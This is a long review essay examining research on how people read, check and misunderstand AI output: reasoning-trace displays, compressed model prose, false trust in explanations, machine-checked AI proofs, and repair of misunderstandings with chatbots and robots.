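The readers interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that reasoning text was long and repetitive, doubled back on itself and made abrupt jumps. Some of these problems can be fixed without changing the text itself. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a system in which another language model divides R1's text into four phases and summarizes each one. The phases are defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. ReTrace can display them as blocks or as a timeline, and users can click through to the original sentences in either view.

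Eighteen people used each display and the plain text to study R1's reasoning on three problems. One was a simple arithmetic problem about how many clips Natalia sells in total if she sells 48 in April and half as many in May. R1 used about 65% of its steps on this problem to check and refine its answer, compared with 88% on a question about medieval dates. Several participants were surprised at how much time the model spent re-evaluating.

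Participants' summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1.0 with the plain text. Reported workload fell from 20.5 to 12.5 on a 100-point scale with the blocks. All but one person preferred a display to the plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". Participants were much better at estimating how much of the reasoning was checking with a display, but the displays showed that figure directly.

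The displays did not save a significant amount of time. They also did not help people judge whether the answer was right, but there was little room for improvement because 17 of the 18 judged correctly with the plain text. Some tasks may even have become harder. Only 8 people found the point at which the model became confident in its answer when they used the timeline, compared with 11 using the plain text and 13 using the blocks. Finding out whether displays help people catch errors would require harder problems. A preference for one display doesn't settle the question, because *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that people's preferences, their success at checking and their trust did not go together.

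The displays from Felder and colleagues are useful because they make it easier to learn what R1 wrote. Felder and colleagues don't claim that this text reflects what happens inside the model, but a tidy outline could make it look like a more reliable record than it is.

### Why the final answer can be hard to read too

R1's reasoning is tiring to read because it is long and repetitive, but people who skip the reasoning and read only the answer may struggle because the prose is compressed. Users have complained so much about the prose of Anthropic's Claude models that some call it "Claudish" and have built translators for it. Sullivan and Koller give an example from one translator, which changes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to "Only owners can merge."

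In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier.

| Construction | Example from a model | Why it may be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | Readers get no signal that a clause is starting |
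| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | Readers have to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The verb does not fit the subject literally |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | Readers have to keep the first word in memory |
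| Unusual word pairs | "verified red" | Readers cannot predict the next word |

All nine frontier models used more inanimate subjects and unusual word sequences than human writers did. Clark and colleagues made this comparison only for the essays, where the human writers were US school students with high marks. For other constructions, they compared the chats with film subtitles, where sentences tend to be short and simple.

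Since human writing on the same subject is hard to find, the researchers also used a second comparison. A translation program turned each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should keep the meaning but change the wording. If a string of nouns disappears in translation, the model could have made its point without it. Most of the constructions became rarer after translation, particularly in chats and coding sessions. In essays the changes were smaller, and related words stayed as far apart as before or moved slightly farther apart.

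Translation programs favour common wording, so they would probably smooth out unusual human prose too. The smaller models provide a partial check, as text from the Llama models changed little, so translation does not remove these constructions from everything. Among three versions of the Olmo model, the change was smallest after basic training alone, larger after training to follow instructions and largest after training to reason. This suggests that later training introduces the constructions, but doesn't show which part of that training is responsible.

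### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code favours short wording, because models have limited space to work in and the reward depends on being right. They tested whether such pressure could change a model's grammar. A small model had to turn lists of facts into sentences, with the reward

R = c·f − λ·n

where c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 if not, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 if not, n is its number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" are equally correct, but the first is one token shorter and so earns slightly more.

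Some runs also had a second penalty, of strength β, for departing from the model's original behavior. In theory, the best strategy then multiplies the original odds of the shorter version by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. If λ = 0.1, β = 0.04 and leaving out "that" saves one token, the odds of leaving it out rise by a factor of about 12. A model that originally left it out half the time would then do so about 92% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it would do so only about 56% of the time.

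Without the second penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on, whereas people include or omit it depending on context. The omission also spread to phrases the model had not trained on, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated constructions, only one changed. "The old house's roof" became more common than "the roof of the old house", but only in runs without the second penalty.

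The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this kind of compression, but not that one produced the prose of Claude or GPT, because Clark and colleagues could not observe how those models were trained. R1-Zero's responses grew longer when it was rewarded for right answers, so that reward does not shorten text by itself. Any pressure towards brevity would have to come from something else, such as a limit on length.

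The trend is not inevitable, whatever its cause. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons covering seven measures in chats, code and essays. In eight of these, the confidence intervals did not overlap. Clark and colleagues can't explain the improvement. They also can't establish that people find the newer model easier to understand, because they did not measure human reading. They inferred the difficulty from earlier experiments on reading times, eye movements and brain responses, and most of those experiments used sentences written for the laboratory. A phrase like "the job you hate" is unlikely to trouble anyone in context. Researchers could test comprehension directly by timing people as they read the original sentences and the translated versions, then asking them what the sentences meant. The follow-up questions in the conversations don't show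 whether people understood, because another Claude model played the user.

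## JEE exam problems: which explanations help readers spot a wrong answer

Reasoning text that is tiring to read could still be useful if it helped people notice wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to work out the answer.

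Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied.

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups from only the question and R1's answer. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

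### What "false trust" measures

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| What people saw | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
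| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The table shows that false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The paper's introduction states the opposite, that reasoning text and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues concede the table's result in a footnote and attribute it to the answer-only participants' limited knowledge. But they recruited all five groups in the same way, so limited knowledge doesn't justify dismissing the comparison.

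The measure also doesn't show what share of the wrong answers people accepted. Suppose someone accepts two of the four right answers and two of the four wrong ones, which gives a false trust of 50%. If an explanation persuades them to accept all four right answers, their false trust falls to 33%, although they still accept the same two wrong ones.

The missing figure can be calculated from the paper's other results. Let t be the share of right answers that people accepted (the paper calls this recall) and w the share of wrong answers they accepted. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of t and 1 − w, which gives

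w = 1 + t − 2 × accuracy

With reasoning text, for example, w = 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning text | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
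| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

The last column comes from a separate table in the paper, where the same rate is labeled "misjudgment". The figures probably differ slightly because the two tables leave out different participants.

By either count, people accepted slightly more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with no explanation, and somewhat fewer with arguments for and against the answer. Reasoning text and summaries made almost no difference. Each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the paper reports no significance tests.

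People accepted about 61% of right answers with no explanation and 76% with reasoning text, which was the clearest change. Palod and colleagues call reasoning text "persuasive but not informative", but text that only persuaded people should also have made them accept more wrong answers. In this sample, reasoning text seems to have helped people recognise right answers but not catch wrong ones. This is uncertain because the sample was small and each person made several judgements.

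### For and against

People who read arguments for and against an answer were as accurate as people who read R1's reasoning text, at 60.4%. The first group rejected more wrong answers but accepted fewer right ones. The abstract nevertheless concludes that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 73% of its answers correctly with reasoning text and 66% with two-sided arguments, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. Out of every 100 answers, people shown two-sided arguments would accept about one fewer wrong answer but reject about seven more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times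 as much harm as rejecting a right one.

In one example of the two-sided arguments, the problem asked for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument in favour used the symmetry of x² cos x, which has the same value at x and −x. Because 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add to 1, combining the two halves of the range removes the denominator and leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2.

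The argument against the recommended answer listed ways to get the problem wrong. For instance, getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate integral leads to π²/4 + 2, another of the four options. This is contrastive in Miller's sense, since it identifies a step that separates the recommended answer from an alternative. A reader who knows some calculus could check that step, but other readers would learn only that mistakes are possible, which is true of any answer.

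Readers of two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers about 11 percentage points less often than readers of one-sided explanations, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often. Two-sided arguments may therefore make people more cautious in general as well as better at spotting errors. The two-sided version could be twice as long, with up to 250 words for each side, so the study can't separate the effect of the opposing argument from that of having more to read.

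The paper also recommends two-sided arguments for people who are unsure whether they can solve a problem. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. When they said they might find it with more time, their accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided arguments, 61.7% with reasoning text and 47.4% with R1's answer alone. But when they said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was slightly higher with reasoning text (58.9%) than with two-sided arguments (56.7%). When they said they already knew the solution, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. These subgroups are small, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

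### The explanation people found most helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes to 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had never seen R1's reasoning, so they could not have reported how R1 reached its answer. The ratings again measured how plausible the explanations seemed to people rather than how faithfully they described R1's reasoning.

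When people called R1's reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. Finding the text hard to follow may therefore have been a useful warning. But people rated the text after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is less likely to call its reasoning helpful.

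### Finding the faulty step

A reader can judge a whole answer without finding the mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong planted errors in GPT-5's solutions and asked 50 students to identify the faulty step. GPT-5 had solved the same problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by a solution, a series of sub-questions, several solutions with a majority vote, and an adapted template from earlier problems.

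False alarms in the table are correct solutions in which students reported an error or said they couldn't tell. The last column counts only flawed solutions in which students had picked out a step as wrong.

| Format | Students who found it most helpful | False alarms | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain steps | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
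| Several solutions and a vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Sub-questions | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Template | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that students preferred structured formats but were better at checking plain steps. The numbers are too small to support all of this. Plans received only two more votes than plain steps, and the difference in false alarms is three responses. Students also noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions, whatever the format.

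Students found the faulty step in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and 12 of 21 with plans, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers had planted errors in only six solutions in each of these formats, so a few errors in hard-to-spot places could have made plans look worse. Each student also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Students who had already read a correct version could compare it with a faulty one, which may have made the task easier than it would be in practice.

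Structure did help in an experiment reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems and looked for the faulty step. They detected 73.5% of errors when the solution was in plain text, 80.6% when they could click through colour-coded steps, 82.5% when it looked like a short computer program, and 85.6% when it was a diagram. The diagram was also the fastest to check, at 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for plain text.

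Lim and colleagues asked the model to solve each problem in a different way, so the content changed along with the format. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways and kept the question and its key figures beside them. That should reduce the effort of checking, the factor that mattered in the maze experiments. However, the study provides little evidence about false alarms, because 450 of the 500 solutions in their collection contained an error and a display that made people suspicious of everything could have done well.

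### How long an explanation should be

The length of an explanation might also affect whether people catch mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement relied on a certain assumption. Seven answers were wrong because the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so that it contradicted the reasoning before it.

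People rejected an estimated 25% of wrong answers when they came with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 13–42%, 36–71% and 17–49%. Explanation length made little difference for right answers, and people accepted 72% to 81% of them.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations may be a "sweet spot". But they sorted the explanations by length after GPT-5 had generated them, so each length covered different questions. Only seven wrong answers were split across the three lengths, so one or two obvious contradictions in the medium group could have produced the result. Even the longest explanation had only 150 words, far fewer than R1 often produces. A better test would show different people the same answer with a short, medium or long explanation.

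Most people who read the short or long explanations accepted the wrong conclusion, even though the explanation itself contradicted it. They didn't need to solve the problem or know any facts to spot the error. Some did notice, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, people can leave the checking to a computer. Mathematicians or an AI write the proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. This makes the answer much more verifiable than highlighting a path in a maze does. People still have to read the theorem to know what it claims, but they can know it is true without following the proof.

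Even someone who checks a proof by hand may not understand it. *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an example. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours going through a difficult proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing."

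One of the people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was in a similar position after it was proved in 2026. The conjecture concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run, and the proof passed Lean's check.

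PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains what the theorem means. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. PSI gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02. An ordinary computer can therefore get most of the information it needs by reading x₄ alone. If x₄ is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and if x₄ is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

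Under the theorem, if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit has substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It may need more readings than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more. This argument explains why the theorem limits quantum computers, but not why an influential bit must always exist, which was the hard part of the proof.

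Scott Aaronson had not yet understood that part when he announced the result. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing it anyway: the proof had a Lean certificate, and other experts had already understood it. He admits he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Four other researchers have since written an explanation for readers who want more detail.

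The certificate could not stop people from misunderstanding what the theorem implied. One computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. As Aaronson points out, the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which he and Ambainis had not expected to exist. It does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern rather than random input.

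### Finding out why a result holds

Understanding a proof also has practical uses once its correctness is settled. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could be substantially faster. Claude disproved that assumption with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Even with a billion numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save less than 2% of the work, so the result matters mainly for theory.

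Claude also verified the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, then worked to understand, simplify and extend the algorithm. It mainly computes selected entries in the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry. Claude's algorithm adapts a 1982 method and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

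Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed, and they explain that this one works because of special properties of the algebraic identity it uses. They also show which other problems the algorithm speeds up, including finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the 3SUM result would not know any of this.

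Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument easier still to follow, at the price of a smaller speed-up. Their version starts from an identity that anyone can check with school algebra. If q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, then

(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁ + (x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂ + x₁(y₃ + q₃) + x₂y₃ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

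Multiplying out the left side confirms this, because everything except p₁q₁ and p₂q₂ cancels. The left side uses seven multiplications to get a result that normally takes two, but many entries of the matrix product can share the first six, and only the seventh belongs to a single entry.

In Karingula and Lovett's construction, each shared multiplication is used for k entries, so there are 6/k of them per entry. That is about 0.07 when k = 81, the smallest value their main theorem allows. Adding the one private multiplication gives about 1.07 per entry instead of two. The algorithm repeats this saving on smaller and smaller blocks. Someone could confirm the identity in a few minutes and still not know why it was useful, as Fortnow found with the proof he had checked.

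AI also helped simplify the proof. A large group of AI agents looked for simpler arguments, and Karingula and Lovett refined it with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Some machine-checked proofs have had less careful treatment. The online repository Hexagon labels AI-written papers by how well people understand them. The result of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a formal proof in Lean, but Hexagon labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

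In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she couldn't find a clear statement of what one component of the proof did, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which put one together from claims scattered across the paper.

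## Chatbots and robots: how people repair a misunderstanding and what it costs

When Moshkovitz couldn't tell what one part of a proof did, she asked a chatbot and got an answer. Marta can't question a score of 0.83 this way, nor can a clinician question a heat map. In a conversation, people can repair a misunderstanding as soon as they notice it, but the work this takes depends on how the machine responds.

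### Who does the work in a repair

Suppose Ines is on the phone, telling Tom how to arrange some patterned tiles. She tells him to put the red tile at the top, but he has two red tiles, so he asks which one she means. Ines can't see his tiles, so she has to think of a feature that might tell the two apart. She says she means the one with three stripes. Tom finds it, puts it in place and says "done". From then on, either of them can call it "the striped one".

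Tom could have saved himself a question by just picking a tile, but if he had picked the wrong one, Ines would have had more to do.

| Step | If Tom asks | If Tom guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the trouble | Tom | Ines, if she ever finds out |
| Requesting clarification | Tom | Nobody |
| Correcting | Ines | Ines, and Tom has to undo his move |
| Confirming | Tom | Tom, but Ines now has reason to check |

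The hardest step for Ines is noticing the misunderstanding, because she can't see the table. Users are in the same position when a chatbot guesses what they mean.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) presents a test built around a similar game. A Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and has to recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Forty people each played one role while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played the other.

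In half the pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board with each message the Worker sent (a "shared view"). The other Helpers saw only the text. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements, so agreeing on short names for the pieces would save effort later. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern was exactly right, how many words each side wrote and how they referred to the pieces. They also had another model label each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance.

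Pairs with a shared view got the pattern right significantly more often, but neither group improved over the four puzzles. In earlier studies, pairs of people without a shared view made up for it by asking more questions and giving fuller descriptions, but the pairs in this study wrote about the same amount with and without it. When a person was the Helper, both the person and GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view, even though they made more mistakes.

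Poelitz and colleagues read the chat logs and concluded that GPT-4.1 often failed to clarify when asked and often failed to update its assumptions after a correction. They give examples but no count, so "often" is their judgement. In one example, GPT-4.1 was the Helper without a shared view and told a person to place a beige piece in the top right corner. When the person asked, "is that right?", the model correctly replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. It could have asked the person to describe what they had placed.

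The other example is less clear-cut. A person had GPT-4.1 place a cream piece and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece without rotating it, so the person had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting. But the model couldn't see the target, and a new pattern might have needed the piece at a different angle, so asking would have been better than guessing whether to rotate it.

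People also adapted more than the model did. They soon shortened a description to "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Some people instead referred to pieces by the identification numbers that the model used to move them, typing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". These instructions were quick to write and hard for the model to misread, but people had to remember which piece each number meant or scroll back to find out.

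Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking for clarification because the answers didn't help. That seems plausible, though the study had no pairs of people for comparison, and many of the pairs in earlier studies spoke instead of typing. Newer models may handle requests for clarification better than GPT-4.1 did.

### A robot that asks first

A machine can prevent some misunderstandings by checking what a person means before it acts. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the example of someone who says "It's dark in here" to a robot. In the evening this probably means "turn on the lamp", and in the early morning "open the curtains". If the robot acts without asking, the person doesn't have to answer a question, but if it acts on the wrong meaning, they have to notice the mistake, undo it and explain again.

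To find out how people experience this trade-off, the researchers had 32 people work with Tiago, a robot with an arm and a moving base. Each person did two pretend jobs, stocking a grocery shelf and preparing an injection for a critically ill patient. Tiago asked half the participants for confirmation before acting, and acted without asking for the other half. In each half, Tiago understood requests correctly for eight people and misread them in plausible ways for the other eight, for example by taking "Can you…?" as a question about its abilities.

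A second robot made scripted indirect requests, so that everyone saw Tiago respond to the same ones. Participants rated how well they and Tiago understood each other and how much effort each side put into communicating. They gave interviews afterwards.

Only Tiago's correctness significantly affected the sense of mutual understanding. The estimates below, from the statistical model, are for participants' own effort in the grocery task, relative to the easiest condition. Higher numbers mean more effort, but the units have no everyday meaning.

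| | Tiago understood | Tiago misread |
|---|---|---|
| Acted at once | 0 | 3.91 |
| Asked first | 1.20 | 1.48 |

If Tiago misreads a share e of requests, acting at once takes people an average effort of 3.91e, while asking first takes 1.20(1 − e) + 1.48e. The two are equal when e is about 0.33, so by this calculation asking first would save people effort only if Tiago misread more than about a third of their requests.

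This calculation is a rough guide at best. The estimate of how much asking helps after a misreading narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .061). Several of the published standard errors are only 0.002, which is implausibly small for 32 people and suggests that the model may not have fitted the data properly. The calculation also counts only effort and leaves out the harm a mistake does, which would be far greater for an injection with the wrong dose than for a misplaced potato.

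The interviews support the general pattern. In the grocery task, people found it tiring to confirm things that seemed obvious, and one "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, they were more willing to spend time on confirmation. One participant whose Tiago never asked for confirmation began doing the checking instead. They first asked whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was, and made the request only after it had identified the right box.

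Zhang and colleagues conclude that people want communication effort to be "balanced", meaning that both partners share it and that the amount depends on how serious a mistake would be. This is a sensible addition to the principle of least collaborative effort, but the evidence for it is weak. Some people who wanted confirmation in the medical task had only heard it described in the interview. Six participants said the stakes didn't affect them because they knew the task was a simulation. The robot that asked first also used more precise names for objects, while the other repeated the participant's own words, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

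### Signs of trouble in 84,000 conversations

Outside the laboratory, nobody interviews people after each conversation, so researchers look for signs of difficulty in what users type. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for these signs in more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health. The conversations came from paid volunteers in the United States who had shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025.

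The researchers looked for two signs. One was a repeated prompt, which a program detected by comparing the wording of each prompt with every earlier one in the conversation. The other was a request for clarification, such as "I don't get your answer", after a confusing response. They trained a small language model to recognise these requests.

Wang and colleagues don't report what share of conversations contained either sign. They give odds ratios, which compare the odds of a sign appearing when people had a certain aim with the odds when they did not. For example, if 10% of conversations without that aim contained a repeated prompt, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 19% of conversations with it did. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

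| What the person wanted | Finance: repeats | Finance: clarification | Health: repeats | Health: clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | (1.22) |
| Learning about a topic | 1.80 | 2.57 | (0.99) | 1.31 |
| Analysis of their own data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | (0.90) |
| Solving a problem | (1.05) | 2.12 | (1.11) | 1.28 |
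| Looking up a fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Looking up a fact had the lowest odds of trouble in every column. In finance, complex research had the highest odds of repeated prompts. In health, getting the AI to carry out or automate a task had the highest odds of them (2.40), but such conversations were rare. Learning about finance had the highest odds of a clarification request, even though learners hand over few decisions to the AI. Wang and colleagues point out that taking in unfamiliar ideas is demanding in itself.

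Some of these differences may reflect how many prompts people sent. Someone who sends only one prompt can't repeat it, and research probably takes more prompts than looking up a fact. The analysis adjusts for the average length of prompts and responses, but not for the number of prompts.

In both finance and health, repeated prompts were less likely when responses were longer, which doesn't support a simple rule such as "keep it short". Each extra word in the average response multiplied the odds of a repeated prompt by about 0.997, so an average that was 100 words longer went with about 26% lower odds. Perhaps longer responses answered more of the question the first time.

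The link between varied vocabulary and repeated prompts also depended on response length. Wang and colleagues measured variety by how long a text could run before fewer than 72% of its words were distinct. When responses were short, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts. This advantage shrank as responses grew longer, and in finance it reversed at around 600 words. The same interaction appeared in health. Varied wording may help a short response cover more of what the person needs, but in a long response it may introduce more terms than they can keep track of.

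A similar pattern appeared in finance with information density, the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives relative to other words. Longer responses were associated with fewer clarification requests when density was low and more when it was high. This is a reason for concern about the compressed prose of some recent models. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have a "complexity budget", so they can cope with one kind of difficulty if the others are modest. This is a reasonable description of the pattern, but the study did not measure such a budget. They also warn against treating the crossover points as general limits.

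The odds of a repeated prompt were about four times as high in Gemini conversations as in ChatGPT conversations. People chose which chatbot to use and may have used them for different things, so this difference doesn't show that Gemini was harder to understand. Also, only about 3,000 of the conversations were with Gemini.

### Misunderstandings that leave no trace

Both signs can appear when nothing has gone wrong. If someone asked a chatbot to calculate the interest on $500 at 4% and then asked the same about $700, the program would count the second question as a repeat because the wording is nearly identical. The clarification detector scored 0.97 out of 1 in testing, but it may do worse on real messages. About 78% of its training examples of confusion caused by the AI were synthetic, and the researchers tested it on held-back examples from the same mix.

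The signs also miss people who give up, ask a friend or search elsewhere. Above all, they miss misunderstandings that nobody notices. The share of conversations with a visible repair is roughly

share misunderstood × share of those in which the person notices and asks

Suppose one style of response misleads 10% of readers, and 60% of those readers notice and ask about it, so 6% of all readers ask. Another style misleads 15%, but only 30% of those notice and ask, so 4.5% of all readers ask. Anyone who counted only these repair requests would prefer the second style, even though it misleads more people.

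The puzzle study shows that this can happen in practice, since pairs without a shared view made more mistakes but fewer repairs. Poelitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. The low odds of repair when people look up facts may have a similar explanation. Someone who asks for this year's tax allowance and gets last year's has no reason to ask again unless they notice the error.

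### Missing information and vague wording

Some misunderstandings may be easier to notice than others. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, compared two kinds of misunderstanding. They asked 126 people to work with a partner to plan three astronomy columns for a social media account and write a 500-word article for one of them. The partner was either an AI or someone working for the researchers who posed as another participant.

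During the task, the partner caused misunderstandings on purpose. Some of its messages omitted something important, for instance by responding to only part of the participant's plan. Others were ambiguous, such as "This option still needs consideration." Chen and Zhang expected ambiguous messages to do more damage, because people can misread one and carry on without realising it.

The results support this. Compared with omissions, vague messages lowered people's ratings of the communication by 0.42 standard deviations, experts' scores for the finished work by 0.37, and trust in the partner by 0.22. Trust fell slightly further when the partner was an AI.

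The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the paper is inconsistent on important points. According to the abstract, the AI's omissions caused the loss of trust, but according to the results and conclusion, vague messages did. In one description of the study, each participant encountered both kinds of misunderstanding but rated their trust only once, at the end, so the rating can't show which kind lowered it. In another, each participant was assigned to one of four conditions, which would allow the comparison but conflicts with the first description.

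Chen and Zhang also recorded how many seconds people took to resolve each misunderstanding. Those times would have been more direct evidence that omissions are easier to repair, but the paper reports communication results only from the ratings.

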